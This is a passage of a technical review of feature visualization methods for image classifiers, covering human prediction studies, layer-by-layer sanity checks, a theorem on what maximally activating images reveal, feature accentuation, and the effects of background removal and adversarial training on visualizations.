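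ViT was the hardest network to predict, but this result combines all four groups, including the people who saw no pictures. It may be harder to guess how covering part of a photograph affects ViT, whatever its pictures look like. The results also don't establish whether MACO helps equally on all three networks. Fel and colleagues chose a statistical model that assumes it does, but a model that let the benefit vary between networks fitted almost equally well.

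A more serious limitation is that all the units were class outputs. Someone who recognises a peacock in the MACO image can choose the copy in which more of the peacock is visible. The word "peacock" might have helped just as much, but no group saw only the class names, so we can't tell how much people learned about the network beyond the class name. The study also had no group that saw photographs.

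### VITAL's ratings and predictions

VITAL makes an image whose activations match those of real reference images. To evaluate it, Görgün and colleagues gave 58 participants three tasks:

1. **Rating against a word.** Participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it.
2. **Rating against photographs.** They saw patches of photographs that strongly activate an inner neuron, and rated how well the images from VITAL and MACO reflected them.
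3. **Describing an image.** They saw an image without a label and described it in a word or a short phrase. A language model then measured how close the description was to the class name.

VITAL did best in all three tasks. In both rating tasks, it received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the description task, its median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher. Even at the fifth percentile, its similarity was nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

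These are large differences, but the tasks measure whether an image is recognisable. As with VITAL's automatic scores, a method that returned a photograph of the class would do very well at the first and third tasks. The comparison with photographs also favours VITAL, because VITAL optimises its image to produce network activations similar to those such patches produce. Returning one of the patches unchanged would presumably earn a 5. The description task is the most demanding of the three, since the label can't influence what people see, but it still includes no questions about the network's behaviour.

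A separate study with 42 participants did. It followed the covering test, using four class outputs and nine inner neurons of ResNet50, and people again rated their confidence from 1 to 3:

| Method | Class outputs: correct (%) | Confidence | Inner neurons: correct (%) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 | 2.81 | 95.24 | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | 2.62 | – | – |
| MACO | 92.86 | 2.51 | 88.89 | 2.14 |
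| Fourier | 90.48 | 2.45 | 87.30 | 2.05 |

The result for inner neurons is more interesting, because an inner neuron has no class name to give away the answer. But the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the class outputs and 126 for the inner neurons. If those counts are right, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on the classes and eight on the neurons.

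All the scores are also surprisingly high for a test on which people reached only about 67% in 2021. The questions were probably much easier, and Görgün and colleagues don't report results for a control group that saw no images. If such a group had scored 83%, as one did in Fel and colleagues' pilot, the Fourier images would have added only a few points and VITAL's images between 12 and 17. Without that group, we can compare the methods with each other but can't calculate how much any of them helped.

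### Recognisable and informative

An image is recognisable if people can say what it shows, and informative if it helps them predict what the unit will do. Images are often both, particularly for class outputs, where people who recognise the class can answer most of the questions. For inner units, an image can be one without being the other. The channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black was relatively easy to predict, although its references didn't show one particular kind of object. A beautiful picture of a zebra could mislead people about a unit that detects only stripes.

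Many evaluations measure only recognisability, including the one in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose raters didn't have to predict any activations.

None of the newer methods in these studies has been shown to beat photographs at prediction. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues left photographs out of their prediction tests, and the three studies that included photographs used the 2017 method or an adjusted version of it. In those three studies, synthetic images at best tied with photographs, in the covering test.

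MACO and VITAL might do better, since both beat the 2017 recipe in direct comparisons. Testing this would require comparing their images with photographs on the same inner units, with a control group that sees no images. For VITAL, the photographs should include the patches it uses as references. If people predict just as well from those patches, synthesising a new image from them doesn't improve prediction.

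## Does the network process these pictures as it processes real images?

In the prediction tests, photographs usually helped people more than synthesised images did, possibly because the network processes the two kinds of image differently. A synthesised image of a cat might activate the "cat" output through neurons that photographs of cats hardly activate. The image would then reveal little about how the network recognises real cats.

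A high activation doesn't show that the network processes an optimised image as it processes a real one. Bladon and Bent warn that their optimised image, which raised the predicted response of the brain's face area much more than a portrait did, isn't necessarily a face to the model in any everyday sense. The optimiser found an input that suits the model's face-like tuning better than a photograph can. We have to look at the layers between the input and the unit to learn whether the network reaches a high activation in the usual way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this for GoogLeNet and the 2017 recipe in *Don't trust your eyes*.

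### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues studied class outputs, because there is no doubt about what a class output should respond to. Their sanity check works like this:

1. Run photographs and class visualizations through the network, and record the activations in every layer.
2. For two images, calculate the rank correlation between their activations in a layer. It is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order from lowest to highest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
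3. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), pairs of photographs from different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs that consist of a photograph and a visualization of the same class ($s_{\text{vis}}$).
4. Rescale the result for each layer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means the "cat" visualization resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an airplane does.

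Comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years of computation. Geirhos and colleagues therefore picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and compared a sample of the pairs.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. So in most of the network, a synthesised image of a cat produces activations about as far from those for real cats as an image of a pizza does.

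The rise at the end is weaker evidence of normal processing than it looks. Optimisation increases the class output, which forces the layers just before it into a fairly typical state, whatever happened in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer don't prove that the network reached them by the same path.

The low scores in the early layers are also less worrying. These layers respond to edges and colours, which cats and airplanes share, so $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{diff}}$ can be close together. If they are 0.32 and 0.30, a visualization with a similarity of 0.30 scores 0, and one with 0.31 scores 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01, and they accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features. The low scores in the middle layers are more concerning. *Feature Visualization*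 describes units there that respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat ought to activate the same ones as a real cat.

Some of the difference may come from layout. The check compares activations position by position, and the largest layer has 112 × 112 positions in each of 64 channels, or 802,816 values. Photographers tend to put the subject near the centre, whereas a synthesised image often has eyes and fur all over. Such an image could activate the same channels as a photograph but at different positions, and so get a low score. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

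Another possible explanation is that any unusual image would fail. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So a moderate change in the kind of photograph doesn't explain the failure. However, this control compares the unusual photographs with one another rather than with ImageNet photographs. Two odd pictures of the same thing may well resemble each other even if the network processes both oddly.

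### What passing or failing means

Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow in a meadow, the picture will pass without revealing that the cow is irrelevant. Real photographs also pass by definition, whether or not they explain what a unit responds to.

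Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images, but a low score is harder to interpret than they allow. Optimisation is meant to separate what causes an output from what merely correlates with it. An image of bare stripes might be an excellent explanation of what drives the "zebra" output, yet it would probably score below 1 because it wouldn't activate the channels for legs, manes and grass, as photographs of zebras do. It still shouldn't score 0 in the middle layers, since real zebras activate the stripe channels too. A moderate shortfall is therefore ambiguous, but a score near zero across most of the network is clear evidence for their conclusion.

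The result also comes from one network, one recipe and ten classes, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might behave differently. They advise using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, looking at dataset examples as well, and running the check on every new method.

### What the extremes reveal about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while hardly changing its accuracy (in one case it fell from 69.1% to 68.7%). This raises the more general question of how much we can infer about a unit's response to other images from the image that activates it most.

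They prove that if all we know about a function is its maximum and minimum values and exactly where they occur, no method of predicting its other values has a better guarantee than always guessing the midpoint between those two values.

To state this formally, let $f$ be a unit whose inputs have $d$ values between 0 and 1 and whose activation also lies between 0 and 1. The visualization provides four items:

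$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

This is generous, because it assumes that the optimiser finds the true extremes and that we see the least activating image as well as the most activating one. A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns the four items into a prediction for every input. The simplest decoder always predicts $m = (f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$, and its error is never more than half the range:

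$$\sup_x |f(x) - m| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The theorem is that for every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in a given class, the class contains a function $f'$ with the same four items, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

$$\sup_x |f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

A cleverer decoder may do better on some functions, but it can't promise to do better on all of them.

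An example with a single input between 0 and 1 shows why. Take two functions, each made of two straight lines that meet at $x = 0.5$:

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0.04x & x \le 0.5 \\ 1.96x - 0.96 & x > 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 1.96x & x \le 0.5 \\ 0.04x + 0.96 & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so their four items are identical. But at $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is 0.02 and $f_2$ is 0.98. A decoder has to make the same prediction for both, because it receives the same information. If it predicts 0.5, it is wrong by 0.48 either way. If it predicts 0.9, it is wrong by only 0.08 on $f_2$ but by 0.88 on $f_1$. The proof by Geirhos and colleagues uses a similar pair with flat sections, which makes the values at the halfway point exactly 0 and 1 and the unavoidable error exactly 0.5.

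We can think of $x$ as how complete a pattern is, from absent to perfect. Then $f_1$ is a unit that barely activates until the pattern is more than half complete, and $f_2$ is a unit that responds strongly to a rough resemblance. Whether a blurry or partly hidden dog will activate a dog unit depends on which kind of unit it is, but the visualization doesn't show this because it is the same for both kinds.

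### Which assumptions help

Knowing more about the function might rule out one of the two candidates. Geirhos and colleagues therefore considered a series of assumptions, most of them increasingly strong, and three goals: predicting $f(x)$ exactly, predicting it within a chosen error, and telling only whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The table combines the first two goals because their answers are always the same.

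| Assumption about $f$ | Meaning | Predict $f(x)$, exactly or approximately? | Tell which extreme $f(x)$ is nearer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any function at all | No | No |
| Neural network | Layers of weighted sums and simple rules | No | No |
| Trained neural network | A network that minimises its average error on some data | No | No |
| Limited steepness | $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $L$ is known | No | Only for small $L$ |
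| Piecewise linear | Straight or flat pieces joined together | No | No |
| Monotonic | Raising the inputs never lowers $f$, or never raises it | No | No |
| Convex | $f$ never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Linear, several inputs | A weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
| Linear, one input | A straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | The same value everywhere | Yes | Yes |

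"No" means that no decoder comes with a guarantee, except in special cases such as constant functions. Some predictions may still be correct.

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ account for much of the table. Both are piecewise linear and monotonic, and a large enough neural network can represent any piecewise linear function exactly. Training doesn't rule them out either, since for each one it is possible to construct data that no other function fits better.

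Limiting a function's steepness helps if the limit is tight. In the example, a function that goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 with $L = 1$ must be a straight line, so its value halfway is 0.5. With $L = 1.2$, the value halfway must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Once $L$ reaches 2, both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are possible, so the limit no longer helps. Ordinary image classifiers are very steep in places, as adversarial examples show. Adversarial training tends to make a network less steep, so the theorem leaves more room for reliable visualizations of networks trained this way.

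Convexity also helps a little, lowering the theorem's bound from half of the range to a quarter. A convex function with the same extremes is at most 0.5 at the halfway point, so a guess of 0.25 there is off by at most 0.25.

The row for linear functions with several inputs is the most surprising. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a unit is most active when pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black, and least active when the colours are swapped. The unit might depend entirely on pixel 1, with $f = x_1$, or entirely on pixel 2, with $f = 1 - x_2$. If both pixels are white, the activation is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The extremes show the direction of each pixel's effect on the activation, but not its size.

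If simplicity makes a function easier to infer from its extremes, people should find simpler units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units, using Zimmermann and colleagues' measurements of how well people could predict each unit's responses. Geirhos and colleagues started gradient ascent from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People predicted responses better for units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). Geirhos and colleagues rightly call this evidence preliminary. The correlation weakened when they included later steps, and another measure of linearity, the path's distance from a straight line, had almost no correlation with people's performance (0.02, p = 0.86).

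### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem guarantees that for any unit there exists another function that could be confused with it, but not that training ever produces such a function. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their examples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks do learn them.

This is therefore consistent with the finding that people who see synthetic images predict a unit's responses better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues attribute that success to a lucky match between the person's guesses and the unit, and say the same guesses would be wrong for a different unit with the same visualization. "Lucky" may be too pessimistic, because people bring in knowledge that the theorem leaves out, for example that networks trained on photographs tend to respond similarly to similar-looking things. This knowledge narrows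 the class of possible functions, and the experiments suggest that it is often correct, at least for photographs with very high or very low activations. But people have no way to tell in advance which units will break the pattern.

The theorem is not a reason to prefer dataset examples either. Geirhos and colleagues say that it extends to the five or ten photographs that activate a unit most, since two functions can agree on all of those and differ nearly everywhere else. For example, the units $f_1$ and $f_2$ rank all inputs in the same order, so their top nine photographs would be identical. Photographs from the whole range of activations, which Gorton used, would separate them, because $f_1$ would barely activate for half of the inputs.

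Strictly speaking, the theorem also doesn't cover most images made in practice, because it concerns exact maxima and a regularised image maximises something else. For instance, Yamauchi and colleagues used MACO to make an image for a group of neurons. MACO fixes the image's spectrum, so the result is very unlikely to be the image that activates those neurons most.

This can be an advantage. In a remark on linear functions, Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make them predictable. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and we subtract an L2 penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, the best image is

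$$x^* = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

as long as its pixel values stay within range. The picture is then a scaled copy of the weights, and it shows how much each pixel matters as well as in which direction.

For other functions, a penalty helps less. Subtracting $0.1x^2$ from $f_1$ and $f_2$ leaves the best input for $f_1$ at 1 but moves the best input for $f_2$ to 0.5, because beyond that point $f_2$ increases by less than the penalty does. The two units now have different pictures. But many other functions have the same penalised optimum and activation as $f_1$, including the straight line $f(x) = x$, which is 0.5 at the halfway point, where $f_1$ is 0.02. Learning that the penalised optimum is at 1, with an activation of 1, only lowers the highest possible value at the halfway point from 1 to 0.925. So regularisation changes what we can learn about a unit from its picture, and may let us learn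 somewhat more, but most of the uncertainty remains.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest either making stronger assumptions about the network, for example by building it differently, or moving away from activation maximization altogether. VITAL does the latter by matching the activations of real images. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to VITAL, but the underlying problem does. For an inner neuron, VITAL's references are the patches that activate it most, and these would be the same for $f_1$ and $f_2$. Weighting by relevance might lead to different pictures, but nothing guarantees it.

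### Starting from a real photograph

*Feature Accentuation* is a more direct reply to the sanity check. Its method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and strengthens one feature while keeping the network's early activations close to those for the photograph. It maximises

$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda \lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert$$

where $f$ is the chosen unit, $h$ gives the activations in an early layer, and $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. The same $\tau$ applies to both images, so that they stay aligned. Each step averages over 16 such transformations, and the optimiser adjusts the image's frequencies, as in the 2017 recipe.

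If $\lambda$ is too small, new patterns appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. The useful range differs between networks, but *Feature Accentuation* reports that it is about the same for different photographs in the same network, so a researcher only has to find it once per network.

The method measures distance in an early layer because faint patterns add little to the distance between pixels. Take a uniform grey image with a value of 0.50, another with 0.52, and a third with fine stripes that alternate between the two values. The uniform images typically differ by 0.02 per pixel, but the striped image differs from each of them by only about 0.014, so it is closer to both than they are to each other. Yet it looks the most different to a person, and produces the most different activations in a network's early layers, because it contains edges. Penalizing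 distance in an early layer therefore discourages faint texture in the background and concentrates the changes on the parts of the photograph that matter. Using a late layer instead led to distorted images.

The resulting pictures can help explain mistakes. When a network classified a barber's shop as a truck, strengthening "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck, which suggests that the curtain caused the error.

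To check the paths images take through the network, *Feature Accentuation* adapted the test by Geirhos and colleagues, using Pearson correlation instead of rank correlation. It took 1,751 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes that the network had classified correctly, and altered each one to strengthen its correct class, using five values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 10. It then measured how similar each result's activations were to those of photographs of the same class, excluding the one it was made from.

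Conventional visualizations again did badly. The accentuated images did as well as real photographs, and slightly better on average, so the paper calls them "super-natural". Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), their paths became more like those of conventional visualizations. With a very strong penalty, the match was good in the early layers but got worse in the later ones, so a moderate value was best.

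Much of this success comes from the starting point. An unchanged photograph of the right class would already match real photographs well, and the penalty keeps the early layers close to that photograph. More interestingly, the changes improved the match in later layers. But an image that matches real photographs better than they match each other isn't necessarily more natural. Suppose that each photograph's activations consist of a part that the whole class shares and an equally large part of its own. Two photographs would then have a correlation of 0.5, whereas an image with only the shared part would have a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. Strengthening the class probably moves an image towards the shared part, which makes it more typical than real photographs are.

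The test also covers only the easy case, where the method strengthens the class that the photograph already belongs to. In the example of the barber's shop, the method strengthened a class that the photograph doesn't belong to, and the path might look very different there. *Feature Accentuation* warns of an extreme case in which strengthening "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produces something like a school bus, although the iguana had lowered the score for that class. The paper therefore recommends masking the picture with a map of where the feature was active in the original photograph.

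*Feature Accentuation* also tested whether the picture depends on what the network has learned, by replacing more and more of the network's weights with random ones. The changes to a photograph of a bird lost their connection to the chosen class and eventually stopped. This should happen if the picture depends on what the network has learned, but the test used only one photograph, and the result arose partly because the penalty came to dominate.

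In a test with 298 people, accentuated images also had a slight lead over photographs. Participants predicted which of two similar image patches would activate a GoogLeNet unit, and the test focused on cases where the unit's top photograph was a poor guide. Average accuracy was 50.3% without an explanation, 55.9% with the unit's top photograph and 58.4% with an accentuated image. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but it also gives a standard error of about 5 points for each average, so the 2.5-point lead over photographs could easily be chance.

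### Other evidence on recent methods

Researchers have mostly evaluated other recent methods with related measures. One is the plausibility score from the work on MACO, which *Sparks of Explainability* also uses. It compares visualizations with real images in the network's intermediate layers, so it addresses much the same question as the sanity check, but it doesn't include the typical distances within and between classes. MACO's distances were clearly smaller than the Fourier method's, but without those reference values we can't tell whether its images are close to real ones or just closer than the Fourier method's.

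Görgün and colleagues examined one layer of ResNet50, the last before its class scores. They plotted the layer's activations for photographs of five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map, and each breed formed its own cluster. Images from the Fourier-based methods all landed in one spot, away from all the photographs. DeepInversion's images fell in the correct clusters, although people could hardly recognise a dog in them. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the clusters.

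DeepInversion's result shows that an image can resemble real images in the network's last layers and still look wrong to people. VITAL's design nearly guarantees both its result and its near-perfect accuracy on ResNet50. The map also covers only the end of the network, where even the 2017 recipe did comparatively well in GoogLeNet.

The full sanity check would be a harder test for VITAL, and not entirely fair. VITAL's loss ignores position, so its image may produce a strong response on the right where a reference produces it on the left, and a position-by-position correlation can then be close to zero. A low score in the early and middle layers could therefore mean either that the network processes VITAL's images differently from photographs or only that their parts are in different places.

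## Why do these methods leave the training data untouched, and what does changing it do?

The methods described so far change the objective, the coordinates, the starting point or the image model, but they all leave the trained network unchanged. Researchers seldom defend this choice, which follows largely from the purpose of feature visualization. Practical limits also often rule out changing the network.

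### Reasons for leaving the data alone

Training data affects a visualization mainly through the weights. If $D$ is the training set, $L$ the error and $\theta$ the weights, the two stages are

$$\theta_D = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(\theta; x, y), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x \big( f_{\theta_D}(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

The photographs don't appear in the formula for $x^*$ unless the regulariser $R$ uses them. As *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) notes, the weights stay fixed during activation maximization, so editing the photographs has no effect unless someone retrains the network, which produces different weights.

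These methods leave the training data untouched mainly because changing it means retraining, which produces a different network from the one to be explained. Someone who wants to know why a network in use mislabels certain photographs needs a visualization of that network, not of another with the same architecture. Sources state the premise of this argument more often than its conclusion. For example, Fel and colleagues call visualizations with hand-made penalties or random transformations faithful because they "only depend on the model under study". The conclusion that researchers should therefore not retrain the model is an inference, though a short one.

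Retraining is also an unattractive way to get a clearer picture because it takes so much computation. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made 110 passes through ImageNet to train one network. With 1.2 million photographs, that is at least 132 million gradient calculations. The same number would be enough to make about 50,000 visualizations with the 2017 recipe, which takes 2,560 steps per image. This comparison is rough, and nobody cites it as a reason for leaving the training data untouched.

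Often the training data can't be edited because it isn't available. Yin and colleagues developed DeepInversion for this reason, but they were writing about training a student network, so applying the point to feature visualization is again an inference. Even when the photographs are available, editing them may require extra information. Nielsen and colleagues needed masks to separate objects from backgrounds, and they state that such masks may not exist for other datasets.

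Finally, researchers can use a method that works on any trained network to compare many networks. Görgün and colleagues applied VITAL to five networks already trained on ImageNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine. If they had retrained those nine on edited photographs, they would have measured the interpretability of nine networks that nobody uses. Görgün and colleagues present VITAL's wide applicability as an advantage, but they don't give it as a reason for leaving the training data unchanged.

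### Untouched but not unused

A method can leave the training data as it is and still use data to make the image. The amount varies enormously:

| Method | What it takes from data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty, total variation, random transformations | Nothing | None |
| Colour decorrelation | Correlations between red, green and blue in the training set | Six numbers |
| MACO | Average spectrum of natural images, such as ImageNet | One magnitude per frequency |
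| DeepInversion | Training-set statistics that batch normalisation has stored in the network | A mean and a variance per channel |
| Feature Accentuation | A real photograph as the starting point | One photograph |
| VITAL | Reference images, usually from the training set | 50 photographs or patches per unit |
| DGN-AM | A generator that has learned from ImageNet photographs | Millions of weights |
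| DEXTER | A diffusion model and a language model that have learned from separate collections | Millions of weights |

When a person chooses the penalty strength by looking at the results, their idea of a natural image also affects the outcome, but that idea isn't data in the sense used in this table.

Someone who has downloaded a network without its training images can still use an L2 penalty or DeepInversion. MACO needs a collection of natural images only once, while VITAL needs suitable photographs for every unit.

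### Training without backgrounds

Nielsen and colleagues did change the training data. They suspected that visualizations are hard to recognise partly because networks learn from backgrounds as well as objects, whereas people can recognise an object in almost any setting. A network trained only on the objects might therefore produce clearer visualizations.

They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with 20 classes, because it includes segmentation maps, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. They trained four ResNet18 networks for 100 passes through the data, with identical settings but different photographs:

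- **Original:** the photographs as they are.
- **Black background:** every pixel outside the object set to zero.
- **Noise background:** random Gaussian noise outside the object, so that the network couldn't learn to associate black with background.
- **Mixed:** half original photographs and half with black backgrounds.

All four networks used the same validation photographs, with backgrounds intact. Nielsen and colleagues then maximised each network's class outputs with the same L2 penalty. They chose a basic method so that differences between the images would come from training.

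| Training photographs | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.49 | 94.81 | Mostly noise, with flecks of green for "potted plant" |
| Black background | 99.62 | 83.55 | Ears and eyes for "cat", an orange pot and green leaves for "potted plant" |
| Noise background | 99.69 | 78.95 | Sharper edges for "cat" but no recognisable cat, and only noise for "TV monitor" |
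| Mixed | 99.95 | 88.84 | Recognisable objects with parts of their surroundings, such as a table under the plant |

The researchers based these descriptions on judging the images by eye, with no numerical measure and no participants, and the paper shows only four classes. They say quantitative metrics should confirm their conclusions, but correctly note that there is no consensus on which to use. Still, a version of the prediction test that Borowski and colleagues had published three years earlier could at least have shown whether the clearer images helped people.

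The networks trained on altered data gained less than half a percentage point in training accuracy over the ordinary network, and were 6 to 16 points less accurate on the validation photographs. The one trained with noise backgrounds made about four times as many validation errors as the ordinary network. The paper's conclusion that altered training "improved overall accuracy of each model" therefore holds only for training accuracy.

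Nielsen and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy, because they regard background removal as a form of robust training, and robust networks tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. But they didn't measure whether their networks are robust to small perturbations. A simpler explanation is that two of the networks were trained without real backgrounds and then validated on images that had them. The mixed network was trained with some real backgrounds, and it lost the least accuracy.

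The L2 penalty may also have favoured the network trained on photographs with black backgrounds. It pulls every pixel value towards zero, which is the value of those backgrounds. If the penalty and the photographs used the same scale, the penalty made the generated images more like that network's training photographs. Generating images with total variation or random transformations instead would show whether the advantage depends on the penalty.

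Such a test would also be fairer to the ordinary network, because an L2 penalty is one of the weakest remedies for noise. The paper's introduction shows an image for "bird" with recognisable eyes, beaks and feathers, which the researchers generated from a ResNet18 trained on PASCAL VOC, using regularisers. So removing backgrounds isn't the only way to get a recognisable image from this architecture and dataset.

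The mixed network's images are perhaps the most informative. When half of the training photographs kept their backgrounds, parts of the surroundings reappeared in the visualizations. This suggests that networks learn from the surroundings when they can, as Nielsen and colleagues suspected, and that the black-background network's images are clean because that network had no surroundings to learn from.

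Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks on altered photographs, but only to check that DGN-AM's images would show the alterations. They still wanted to explain the original network. The noise in Nielsen and colleagues' "TV monitor" image might also be evidence that the images reflect the training photographs, but the ordinary network's images were noisy too, so we can't tell.

Removing backgrounds from larger datasets would require an automatic way to find the objects. Nielsen and colleagues tried segmentation networks but found none that worked efficiently and reliably on all the datasets they tested. They also tried attribution, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, but it didn't separate objects from backgrounds accurately enough.

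### Changing the training method instead

Adversarial training keeps the same collection of photographs and labels but changes how the network learns from them. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs and their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use the gradient to find a small change to each photograph that raises the error as much as possible.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the changed photographs.

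The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta; x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Engstrom and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 3, measured as ordinary distance between images with values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image, this allows a change of $3/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.008$ per value, or about 2/255, which most people wouldn't notice. They took seven gradient steps to find each change, so every photograph needed about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

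The distinction between method and dataset isn't perfectly sharp. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, since the network learns from altered photographs. But these alterations depend on the network's current weights and must be recalculated after every update, whereas the black backgrounds in PASCAL VOC were ready before training began and would have been the same for any network.

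The two approaches also remove different things. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns but leaves the backgrounds in place, so the network can still learn that certain objects appear in certain settings. Wong and colleagues give the example of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose visualizations for "quill" included a feather-like texture and what seemed to be a glass bottle in the background. A network trained only on cut-out quills would probably not have shown the bottle.

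### Why the images become clearer

The linear unit from the discussion of noise shows how this can work. It has 150,528 weights of size 0.01, with matching signs in one 32-by-32 square and random signs everywhere else. For a linear unit, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the activation by at most $\epsilon$ times the norm of the weights:

$$3 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 11.6$$

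Visibly brightening the square changes it by only about 6.1, so an imperceptible perturbation can outweigh the pattern that people see. Now set all the weights outside the square to zero. The square still contributes 6.1, but the largest effect of a perturbation falls to

$$3 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.7$$

Adversarial training rewards this kind of change. The change makes the gradient outside the square zero, so plain gradient ascent produces a clean picture. It needs no penalty or blur because the noise is gone from the unit itself.

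*Feature Purification* (2020) offers a similar explanation for real networks. According to its theory, ordinary training leaves each feature with "dense mixtures", which look meaningless to people, and adversarial training removes them. In its experiments with a ResNet-34, adversarial training made plain visualizations of deep layers meaningful. However, the theory doesn't yet cover deep networks, and the paper presents extending it to them only as a hope.

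### Recognisable images without regularisers

Early evidence came from Tsipras and colleagues, who studied gradients rather than feature visualizations. The gradient of the error with respect to the pixels looked like noise in ordinary networks, but in adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other visible parts of the photograph. Tsipras and colleagues then altered real photographs by following the gradient much further than in training, with a distance limit of 40 instead of 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The photographs became noisy with the ordinary network but took on visible characteristics of another class with the adversarially trained one. The researchers call these experiments exploratory.

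Engstrom and colleagues tested feature visualization directly. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". They then maximised individual neurons in the last hidden layer, starting from noise or from random photographs and using no regulariser:

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_\delta R_i(x_0 + \delta)$$

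Here $R_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $x_0$ is the starting image. The search ran for 200 steps, with a limit on $\delta$ so loose that it had little effect.

The results for the ordinary network often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns, while those for the adversarially trained network showed recognisable things. Optimising for a given neuron in the adversarially trained network produced the same concept from different starting images. That concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most, so it is less likely to be an artefact of the optimisation.

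Regularisation didn't close the gap. Engstrom and colleagues added random shifts and rotations when visualizing an ordinary VGG16, the architecture that gave them the best-looking regularised images. These images looked better than unregularised ones but were still much less recognisable than the robust network's. This comparison was also made by eye.

Engstrom and colleagues changed one photograph until its last-hidden-layer activations were close to those of another. With the ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the original. With the robust network, it resembled the target, even when the target belonged to a class outside the training set. So in an ordinary network, two images can look completely different and have nearly the same activations in this layer. Methods such as VITAL that match real activations therefore can't rely on this layer alone to make the picture look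 right. VITAL reduces the problem by matching several layers, including early ones.

The effect also occurs with robustness methods other than adversarial training. Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that it leads to images that resemble the target class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, reports the same tendency for other robustness methods.

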